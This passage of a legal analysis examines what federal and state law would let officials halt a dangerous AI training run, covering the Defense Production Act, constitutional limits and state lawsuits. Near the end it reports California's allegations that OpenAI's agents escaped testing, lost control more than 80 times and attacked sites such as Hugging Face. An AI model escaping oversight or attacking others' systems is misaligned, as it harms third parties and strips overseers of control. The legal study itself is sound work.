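The President may act under an existing emergency if it covers the danger, as happened with TikTok, but must declare a new emergency for a new threat. The 2015 hacking emergency is therefore a plausible basis for acting against people who steal model weights, but a poor one for acting against a model that is dangerous while still held by its developer.

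An emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, and Presidents routinely do. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, which President Carter declared in 1979 over the hostage crisis in Iran. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but opponents may need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

Courts may be unable to review the declaration itself. The government argued in *Learning Resources* that they cannot, and the Supreme Court decided the case without settling the question. The Texas company would therefore be wise to rely on the foreign-interest test and argue that no foreigner has an interest in its chips, which would be harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to argue.

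## The Defense Production Act and the power to allocate computing

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) does not require a foreign threat or a foreign owner. Congress passed it during the Korean War so that the President could direct American industry towards military needs, and it applies to the Texas company as much as to a steel mill. But its powers are meant to get things made and delivered, and the official would have to use them to stop something from being made.

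### Priority, allocation and information

Section 4511(a) of title 50 of the U.S. Code lets the President require a company to accept a national-defence contract and perform it before its other work. Six federal agencies share this power, under regulations that BIS administers. An agency uses it by rating an order, which the company must then fill before unrated ones. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this priority power the Act's workhorse, and agencies regularly use it to buy software as well as weapons. By default, a company may refuse a rated order for something it doesn't supply, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

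The same section lets the President "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence. During the Korean War the government used this power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. The power is still rarely used and largely untested. Bullock and colleagues write that nobody has used it since the end of the Cold War, but they overlook an April 2020 rule in which the Federal Emergency Management Agency cited it to keep scarce masks and gloves from leaving the country.

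Section 705 of the Act lets the President collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". BIS has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defence. It last surveyed the AI sector in 1994.

### National defence and the civilian market

Congress has repeatedly widened the Act's definition of "national defense" (50 U.S.C. § 4552). The definition now includes military and energy production, homeland security, space, and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". According to government guidance that Bullock and colleagues cite, officials can use the priority and allocation powers to protect against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters.

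If the tests on day 60 show that the Texas model could break into power stations, stopping it would arguably promote the national defence. The chips are probably "materials" and the data centre a "facility", since the Act defines both words broadly. The government's difficulty is that forbidding a company to use its own chips may not count as a way to "allocate" them.

Under section 4511(b), the President may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after making two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for any use of the priority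 and allocation powers, but the statute applies them only to controls on general distribution.

A rule deciding which American companies may buy advanced chips would need both findings, but an order to halt training at one cluster in Texas probably would not. That makes a single halt order easier to issue than the licensing scheme Bullock and colleagues had in mind. The halt order would also look less like an effort to manage a shortage.

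### An expiry date of December 11

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Those provisions were due to lapse on September 30, 2026, but Congress extended them to December 11 in a stopgap funding law. The President signed the law on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Section 2004 of the law changed the expiration date in section 4564(a) of title 50 of the U.S. Code and left the Act's powers unchanged.

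Government funding runs out on the same day. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on November 30 that Congress had not passed another stopgap, though senators expected one lasting until February or March. That bill would be a natural place to extend the DPA, but Congress would have to include the extension explicitly. Without an extension, the official in Texas could not issue new priority or allocation orders from December 12. A President who acted anyway would be acting without statutory authority, as President Truman did when he seized the steel mills in 1952.

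A longer renewal is pending in the House. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would extend the Act until September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0, but as of August no senator had introduced a companion bill. The House bill would change the test for a priority or allocation order from "necessary or appropriate" to "necessary". Controls on general distribution would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, and would be limited to a year, with one possible extension of 180 days. (The Congressional Research Service again reads the emergency condition as covering priority orders in general.) This condition would be easier to meet than the one in IEEPA because the emergency would not have to come from abroad.

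### The 2023 reporting duty

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on IEEPA for its rules on foreign cloud customers and on the DPA's power to collect information for its rules on American developers. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its security measures, who held the weights, and the results of safety tests. The order also covered large computing clusters, including any with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second.

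The Texas company would have had to report under both thresholds. Its planned run is ten times the first threshold. Its chips sustain 10^20 operations a second in practice, so their theoretical maximum must be above the second.

Commerce began requiring reports by late January 2024, and in September BIS proposed a rule that would have made them quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

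Critics had objected that the DPA is about production rather than restriction. Bullock and colleagues find that argument legally dubious. It is also a weak objection to a reporting duty, since the company could report its results and keep training. They concede that the duty was unusual because it required reports indefinitely, in peacetime, whereas earlier surveys recorded an industry at one moment.

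A new President could restore the duty in a day if the DPA is still in force. The duty would help officials gather evidence for a halt order, and they could subpoena the company's test results under section 705. They would still need another power to stop the training run.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the DPA to make an AI developer supply more than it wanted to, rather than to restrict its work. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept those terms. Officials threatened to invoke the DPA or declare the company a supply-chain risk,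 according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

Rozenshtein points out that the two threats were in tension, because one treated Anthropic's technology as essential to defence and the other as a danger. Rozenshtein also distinguishes between two demands the Pentagon could have made. It could have required the existing model without the contractual limits, which the government could defend as the same product on different terms. Or it could have required Anthropic to retrain the model without its safeguards. Retraining looks much more like ordering a new product, and the Act does not clearly let the government compel a company to make something it does not already sell.

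A halt order would be even further from the ordinary use of the Act. The Pentagon wanted something from Anthropic, whereas the official in Texas wants the company to produce nothing.

The Pentagon never invoked the DPA, as Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026) reported. On February 27 President Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). In March Representative Sam Liccardo tried to amend the DPA to bar agencies from retaliating against AI companies. The House Financial Services Committee rejected the amendment, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026).

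Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

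These rulings suggest how judges might treat a DPA order, although they concern whom the government may refuse to buy from and give nobody the power to stop training. The appeals court was willing to defer to officials on whether an AI company posed a security risk, while the California court looked past the government's stated reason and found an unlawful motive.

### Moving computing away from training

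Bullock and colleagues suggest that, besides ordering a developer to put other work first, the government could allocate chips only to companies that met its safety requirements. The Texas company already has its chips, so on day 60 only an order to do other work or an order taking the chips away from the run would affect it.

Suppose the Defense Department places a rated order for the whole cluster for the remaining 56 days, to run its own cyber-defence software. The Texas company does not rent out computing, so it would refuse, and Commerce would have to direct it to accept. The company could then argue that section 4511(a) puts defence contracts ahead only of "any other contract or order", and that it is training the model for itself, under no contract. That argument might fail, because a company that has to deliver the whole cluster cannot also train on it. Even if it did, the government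 would have to pay about $268 million for the computing, at the cluster's running cost, and would need enough real work to fill 100,000 chips. When the contract ended, the company could load the checkpoint from day 60 and continue training.

An allocation order would be cheaper and more direct. Under Commerce's regulations, a type of allocation order called a directive can require a company to "stop or reduce production of an item" or "prohibit the use of selected materials, services, or facilities" (section 700.33 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations). On its face, this would allow an official to order a halt to AI training. The official would cite the danger to critical infrastructure, name the cluster, and forbid the company to train on it until a stated date.

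The rest of the regulations make this much harder. Officials may allocate only if priority orders cannot meet the needs of national defence, or would severely disrupt ordinary supply for a long time. They must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers. Commerce could rewrite these rules, but the new ones would still have to comply with the Act, and since *Loper Bright* judges decide for themselves what "allocate" means. The word ordinarily means sharing something out, which Commerce would not be doing if it forbade the Texas company to train and the chips then sat idle.

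The government would answer that the President may allocate "upon such conditions" as seem necessary, and that a ban on one use is a condition. That is a fair reading of the phrase, but it would let the President ban almost any use of almost any product. A court would probably want clearer authorisation, as the Supreme Court did for tariffs in *Learning Resources*.

### The gold mines of 1942

One precedent is Limitation Order L-208, issued on October 8, 1942 by the War Production Board, which ran much of the wartime economy. The country was short of copper and other metals, and of the miners and equipment to dig them, while gold was of little use in the war. The order required nonessential gold mines to stop breaking new ore within days and to end nearly all operations within 60 days. Some small mines were exempt. The Board revoked the order in the summer of 1945.

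L-208 rested on the Second War Powers Act of 1942, which let the President allocate materials and facilities when defence needs would cause a shortage. Congress reused much of that wording in the DPA in 1950, including the phrase about manner, conditions and extent, but section 4511(a) does not require a shortage. A government lawyer could therefore argue that the DPA's allocation power is at least as broad as the power used to close the mines.

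The mine owners sued for compensation, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court rejected their claim that the government had taken their property. The Court reasoned that officials had only tried to save equipment and manpower for "more essential war uses", and had not occupied the mines or wanted the gold. Justice Harlan dissented, seeing little practical difference between closing the mines and seizing them.

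This precedent supports a halt order better than anything in export law does. The government used an allocation statute to shut lawful businesses, without specifying where the miners or equipment should go. The wartime law did not mention labour, although freeing up miners was one of the main reasons for the order. The Supreme Court did not object to officials using a power over things to move people.

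*Central Eureka* still leaves the government well short of Texas. The owners wanted money for a closure that had ended 13 years earlier, so the case is a poor guide to whether a judge would stop such an order while it was in force. The country was also fighting a world war. The facts differ in other ways:

| | Gold mines, 1942 | Texas run, day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| What was scarce | Miners and mining equipment | Possibly advanced chips |
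| Who needed it | Copper mines and other essential producers | Nobody the official has identified |
| Who had to stop | Nonessential gold mines generally, except small ones | One company |
| What was wrong with the product | The war effort did not need it | It may be dangerous |
| What would remove the reason to stop | Enough miners and equipment for everyone | Evidence that the model is safe |

### Using a shortage as cover

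The Texas company could respond to the order by buying another 100,000 chips and handing its original cluster to the Pentagon. That would solve the official's problem if the worry was a shortage, but not if it was the model, because training could continue on the new chips.

A judge could notice this from the official's file, which would contain test results about hacking or pathogens and nothing about a defence programme short of chips. The order would have gone to one company, days after the tests. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court refused to let the government add a citizenship question to the census because the government's stated reason, enforcing voting rights, was "contrived". For the same reason, a court would probably reject an order based on a chip shortage invented on day 60.

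Under the same decision, officials may have unstated reasons for an order as long as the stated one is genuine. Suppose a blockade of Taiwan had cut off new chips and the military needed a large cluster immediately. Commerce could take the Texas chips, and courts would probably uphold the order even if officials were also relieved that the training had stopped. A severe winter storm might justify a similar order for electricity. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the cluster uses 140 megawatts, which a grid operator short of power could want for homes and hospitals. But officials cannot count on a shortage occurring while a dangerous model is being trained, and an order based on a storm should last only until the storm is over.

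The official might do better to say openly that the model is dangerous. That would avoid the charge of giving a false reason and leave only the argument about what "allocate" means, which the government would probably lose too.

Rozenshtein expects that a developer in this position would obey under protest during the lawsuit and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. The maximum fine for wilfully disobeying a DPA order is $10,000, roughly the cost of running the Texas cluster for three minutes. The House renewal bill would raise the maximum to $100,000. Executives would worry more about the other penalty, up to a year in prison.

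Of the four variants (rented computing, foreign staff, foreign investors and attempted theft), only rented computing makes much difference. A cloud provider already sells computing, so it could not refuse a rated order by saying it does not offer the service. It might have to take chips away from the developer to fill the order, and the Act protects companies from damages when they break other contracts to comply. The government would still need a real use for the computing, and the developer could move its checkpoint to another provider.

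The Act also provides a way to pause training by consent. Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements for the national defence, with the President's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out those agreements. It is among the few parts of the DPA that do not expire on December 11. Bullock and colleagues suggest that developers could use such an agreement to pause large training runs or limit how fast they grow. If the Texas company wanted to stop but feared that its rivals would carry on, they could all agree to pause together. An agreement would not stop a company determined to finish its run, because that company could decline to sign.

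## Presidential action without a statute, and constitutional limits

If no statute applies, the President could still order the Texas company to stop and claim that the Constitution gives the President that power. President Truman made a similar claim when he seized steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court rejected it.

### *Youngstown* and the steel mills

On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because he feared that an impending strike would cause a shortage of weapons. His lawyers relied on his general powers as chief executive and commander in chief, not on a statute. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against him. Justice Black wrote for the majority that a President's power to act must come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither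 authorized the seizure.

Judges now rely more on Justice Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts presidential acts by what Congress has said about them.

| What Congress has done | The President's power | The Texas run |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the act | At its greatest | Only if an existing statute covers the order |
| Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" | The government's best fallback |
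| Shown that it opposes the act | At its "lowest ebb" | Where the company would place the order |

Jackson put the steel seizure in his third category, where presidential power is weakest. Two statutes let the government seize factories under conditions that Truman had not met, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a broader power to seize plants during labour disputes.

The Texas company would argue that Congress has done much the same here. It gave the President emergency power over property only where a foreigner has an interest in it, and power over technology mostly when someone exports it. The government would reply that those laws deal with other subjects and that Congress has never decided who may stop a training run. It could fairly add that the failure of the ENFORCE Act proves little, since most bills die for lack of time. A court might well accept this and put the order in the middle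 row.

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) would give the President little support for stopping a training run without a statute. The Supreme Court let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran without specific authorization, partly because Congress had long accepted such settlements. Presidents have no similar history of stopping private computing. Justice Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown* (1952) also gave Presidents more latitude to use force against the outside world than at home. The President's claim to act alone would be stronger if the half-trained model were already attacking a power grid, but on day 60 the official has only test results.

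The timing is less reassuring for the company. The Court ruled 55 days after Truman seized the steel mills, and the government held them for nearly all of that time. The Texas run has 56 days left on day 60, so if the president halted it then and a ruling took as long, the ruling would come one day before the run was scheduled to end.

### The major questions doctrine

A President who wants to avoid Truman's problem of acting without a statute will cite one, however old. The order would then face the major questions doctrine, which defeated the power-plant rule in *West Virginia v. EPA*. The doctrine requires clear authorisation because judges presume that Congress does not settle matters of vast economic or political significance in vague or minor provisions. Judges are more sceptical when the statute is old, its use is new, or Congress has a history of debating the question without acting.

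In 2021 the Court used this reasoning against a different kind of halt order. During the pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had barred landlords in most of the country from evicting tenants. It relied on a 1944 law about stopping the spread of disease, which gives examples such as fumigation and pest extermination. The Court found that the law did not authorize the ban, and asked whether the agency could also require free grocery deliveries to the sick.

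Judges would probably assess the Texas order as in the grocery question, by asking what else the official could do under the same reading of the law. The government would have no good answer if it relied on the Defense Production Act, because its reading would also let Commerce close a car factory. That problem would remain even though the order is small by cost alone, with the $556 million run costing roughly 0.13% as much as the $430 billion in student debt relief that the Court rejected in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023).

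The government's best reply to the major questions doctrine is that its order concerns national security. In a 2025 opinion, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. That could help the government defend an order about foreign spies, though less so an order about an American company's work in its own building. The company may not need the doctrine, because three of the six justices who rejected the tariffs in *Learning Resources* relied on ordinary statutory interpretation instead.

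### Two leftover statutes

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close or take over radio stations and certain electronic devices after proclaiming a war or national emergency. Computers give off weak radio signals, so Bullock and colleagues think "device" could arguably cover most data centres, but they doubt that courts would agree. There is good reason for doubt, because the President may close a device only if it is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles", and AI chips are not. Congress was worried that enemy bombers would navigate by American radio signals, and in 1951 Truman relied on the section for a plan to take stations off the air during a raid, though Bullock and colleagues write that nobody has ever used it.

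Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, for up to a year at a time, if publishing the application would harm national security. Disobeying the order can lead to up to two years in prison. The Texas company could avoid the Act by never applying for a patent. If it did apply and received an order, it would only have to keep its training method secret, as it was already doing.

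### What the government gets by asking

Officials cannot compel companies, so they have relied on requests. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with the Commerce Department's AI institute in August 2024, and the government had extended them to Microsoft, Google and xAI by May 2026, according to Perez. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* notes that officials are not using the reviews to block releases.

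An earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 would have set the voluntary pre-release review at 90 days instead of 30, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. David Sacks welcomed the cut because developers could take part without delaying their releases. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials asked for models as close to launch as possible instead of early checkpoints. The day-60 checkpoint in Texas is an early one, so it would fall outside that request.

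OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 went further, because the company held back a finished product. Perez writes that OpenAI complied under protest and traces the government's leverage to the 2024 agreement. News of the delay appeared on June 26, and OpenAI had released the model by July 9. OpenAI could have refused without breaking any law. But Commerce had sent Anthropic its export letter two weeks before the delay, so OpenAI had reason to expect one too. Such a letter would be less of a threat to a company with no foreign users or staff.

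The broadest promises came on September 29, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, during training as well as after release;
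- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

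A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, now oversees the accord. In October it told companies that late reporting of incidents and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Yet the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On December 3 it announced that each company had agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

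Suppose the Texas company had signed, and its auditor found on day 60 that the model was dangerous. The report would go to the board committee, which could press for a halt, but the government could not order one. The company could also legally refuse to hire an auditor. If it falsely told customers that it had one, the Federal Trade Commission might sue, because the agency can act against claims likely to mislead consumers about something important. But that lawsuit would address the false claim and would come too late to affect the training run.

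### Code as speech

Congress could replace these requests with a statute, but the Constitution would limit the statute too. The most debated limit is the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The usual starting point is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get a licence before publishing the source code of his encryption program, Snuffle, online. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states held that this requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a government barrier to speech before it happens. The panel treated source code as expression because cryptographers read it to learn one another's ideas.

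The ruling in *Bernstein*, which Rinehart calls the benchmark, binds nobody, because the court withdrew the opinion within months to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules. The panel left open whether object code is protected, although Mark and Scher say it denied that protection.

Two later rulings are firmer. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges must also consider what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted the program's function, even though the program was partly speech.

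Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which nobody can read as an argument. They also expect courts to protect a model's answers as the user's speech.

Their 2025 paper then assesses two policies. The first is approval regulation, a licensing system that could cover training, the release of weights and customer access. They think it can survive a free-speech challenge if the rules are clear, decisions are prompt, courts can review them, and the government has to justify a refusal. They consider slow agency rulemaking a bigger obstacle to this policy than free speech. The second is classifying AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear secrets. They find the free-speech objection strongest against this policy, because the government would have to show that publication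 threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

A halt order falls somewhere between the two. It resembles a refused licence, but Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment covers AI development, banning it outright would come close to a restraint courts almost never allow. The constitutionality of a halt order therefore depends largely on whether training is speech.

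### Is training speech or conduct?

The best argument that the First Amendment protects training is that training is a step toward producing speech. John Villasenor, a Brookings scholar whom Rinehart quotes, sees a "good (though untested) argument" that companies have a First Amendment right to train large models on lawfully obtained data. The Supreme Court has often protected the steps that lead to speech. In 1983 it struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, and in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) it said that creating information counts as speech. A developer also chooses the training data and which answers to reward, much as an editor shapes a magazine. If officials could forbid that work, they could block a model's output before any of it existed.

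On the other side of the argument, the training run in the Texas data centre communicates nothing to anyone on day 60. Chips are multiplying numbers to produce a file that no person can read, and the official wants to stop them because the finished model could break into power stations, regardless of any opinions it might express. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent New York from closing an adult bookshop over prostitution on the premises, a reason unrelated to the books it sold.

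Training is probably both speech and conduct, but for a narrow halt order, the argument for treating it as conduct is stronger. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the government may restrict conduct that is partly expressive if it has an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than it needs to. An order that stops the computation but leaves the engineers free to publish and talk should pass that test. It would probably fail if emails from the official who issued it showed a dislike of the model's politics.

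An order based on biological risk is harder to defend, because the danger may lie in the text the model writes. A judge could then treat the order as a restriction on content and require a compelling reason and a narrow remedy. Mark and Scher think the government could still win. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful skills, without proof of an imminent attack. They expect some judges to find loss of control of an AI too abstract a threat to justify an order, and to accept the threat of biological weapons much more easily.

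### Due process, takings and delegation

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking property without due process, which usually means notice and a hearing first. Mark and Scher consider this a negligible problem for a licensing system, provided the law specifies what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards. *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) upheld a law that lets inspectors stop dangerous mining immediately, partly because a mine owner could ask for temporary relief and get a decision within five days. Congress could set the same deadline for AI, which would give the Texas company a decision by about day 65.

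The same amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. A temporary halt would rarely count as a taking, since the company keeps its checkpoint and its chips, which it can use for other work. In 2002 the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe as automatically a taking. Deleting the weights would give the company a better claim, because it had spent $288 million on them by day 60. But in 1928 the Court let Virginia cut down diseased cedar trees without paying for them in order to save nearby apple orchards, and a judge might view a dangerous model the same way. A successful claim would normally win the company compensation, which the gold-mine owners sought in *Central Eureka*, but would not restart the run.

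Finally, Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to an official without an "intelligible principle" to guide the official's choices. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only twice, both in 1935, and it kept this lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A law that let Commerce stop any run "in the public interest" might survive a delegation challenge. It would be much less likely to survive a free-speech challenge, because a licensing law that touches speech needs clear standards. Congress would do better to specify which dangers justify stopping a run and what evidence is required.

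## Whether a US state could halt training

States have a general authority, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of people within their borders. The federal government has no equivalent and must trace each of its powers to the Constitution. The Texas legislature could therefore make it illegal to continue a training run after the model fails a safety test, without having to classify training as an export or claim a shortage of chips. The law would still have to respect free speech and due process, which bind the states too.

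State officials, like federal ones, need a law to act under. The Texas legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so an official who learns of the danger on day 60 might have to rely on a governor's emergency order or a court injunction.

### A governor's emergency order

The Texas Disaster Act of 1975 defines a disaster to include an "imminent threat" of widespread damage or injury from any natural or man-made cause, and lists a "cybersecurity event" as one example. Once the governor declares a disaster, the governor's orders have the force of law. The governor can also commandeer private property, subject to compensation, and control who occupies premises in the disaster area. Governor Greg Abbott used the Act in 2020 to close bars and gyms. A declaration lasts 30 days unless the governor renews it, so one renewal would cover the 56 days left in the Texas run.

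On its face, this power fits the standard case better than any federal statute, because it doesn't require an export, a foreigner or a shortage. The word "imminent" is harder to satisfy, because the model on day 60 has harmed nobody, whereas the virus was already spreading in 2020. A judge might accept a short pause while experts examined the model, but would probably be more sceptical of renewing it based on the same test results.

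### What the frontier AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also summarize for the state the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must publish a report before releasing a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, which could help an official learn about a run like the one in Texas.

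None of this lets an official stop training. Only the Attorney General can enforce the developers' duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation, which is what the Texas cluster costs to run for five hours.

If a company promised in its framework to stop training when a model reached some level of danger, SB 53 could still penalise it for carrying on. But companies write these frameworks themselves, and they can dispute what the wording requires. In February, OpenAI rejected a watchdog's claim that it had broken the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

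The reporting duty also has gaps. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the July attack on Hugging Face probably did not qualify on that ground. Prompt reporting also depends on the company noticing the incident. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, KQED reported.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report incidents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban, which would not have covered training anyway.

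Illinois has also adopted a frontier AI law. An earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506 of 2025, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year. An audit could give officials better evidence, but an auditor's finding does not legally require a developer to stop training.

Texas has a broader AI law, in force since January 2026, which forbids developing a system with intent to encourage violence or crime. The state's attorney general can seek an injunction, but must first give the company 60 days to correct the problem. If the notice went out on day 60, that period would end on day 120, four days after the run ended. The law also requires intent, so it would not cover a company whose model was dangerous by accident.

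California came closer to regulating training directly with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which included stopping the training itself, before they started training a covered model. No official could have triggered a shutdown directly, but the Attorney General could have sued for an injunction or, in serious cases, for penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing. The maximum penalty for a run like the one in Texas would be about $56 million.

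### The lawsuits against AI developers

Three lawsuits now ask state judges to restrain AI developers, and two of them explicitly concern the development of new models.

The broadest is a suit that four nonprofits filed in San Francisco on November 12, 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) describes the aim as stopping systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks".

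Their complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- using AI systems to improve themselves recursively;
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
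- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying models that break into other people's computers;
- deploying models that their developers could lose control of.

The first two could cover a model that nobody outside the company has used. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the rights of the whole community. No judge had ruled by November 13.

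California's own suit, filed four days later, is narrower. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also combines unfair competition and public nuisance claims, but it names only OpenAI and focuses on how the company trains and tests its models. It alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from models during training and testing, and that it missed signs that agents had escaped after assuring the public that it closely monitored those tests. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

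California could win everything it has reportedly asked for in its suit against OpenAI and still leave the company free to train, provided OpenAI tested its models more safely. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, surrender of profits, abatement of the alleged nuisance and $2,500 from each defendant per violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the aim as forcing OpenAI to change its business practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

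Florida has asked for something between the two. In June it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT, with claims that include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). On September 28 it asked the judge for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the state's argument that OpenAI and Altman "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". But supporting regulation of the whole industry does not mean agreeing to stop while rivals continue.

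The motion was still pending in mid-November, at least 46 days after Florida filed it. A state official trying to stop the Texas run on day 60 could not wait much longer than that for a first ruling.

OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable models. Headwaters Wire reports that, according to California's complaint, the company announced the pause on September 25 and ended it on October 1. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, describes a pause that followed Florida's filing and would last until OpenAI added safeguards. If California's dates are right, OpenAI announced the pause three days before Florida filed its motion, so the motion did not cause it.

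### What an injunction against training would need

The plaintiff must first have a right to sue. An attorney general does, but since 2004 private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), when it allowed a group to count staff time diverted to fighting the practice as such a loss. A private plaintiff claiming public nuisance must show a special injury, different from the harm to everyone else.

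The plaintiff must then show that the training is legally wrong. A practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another law, as hacking a company's servers plainly can. No California law forbids developing superintelligence, so the nonprofits' case against developing it looks weak unless a judge finds the practice unfair.

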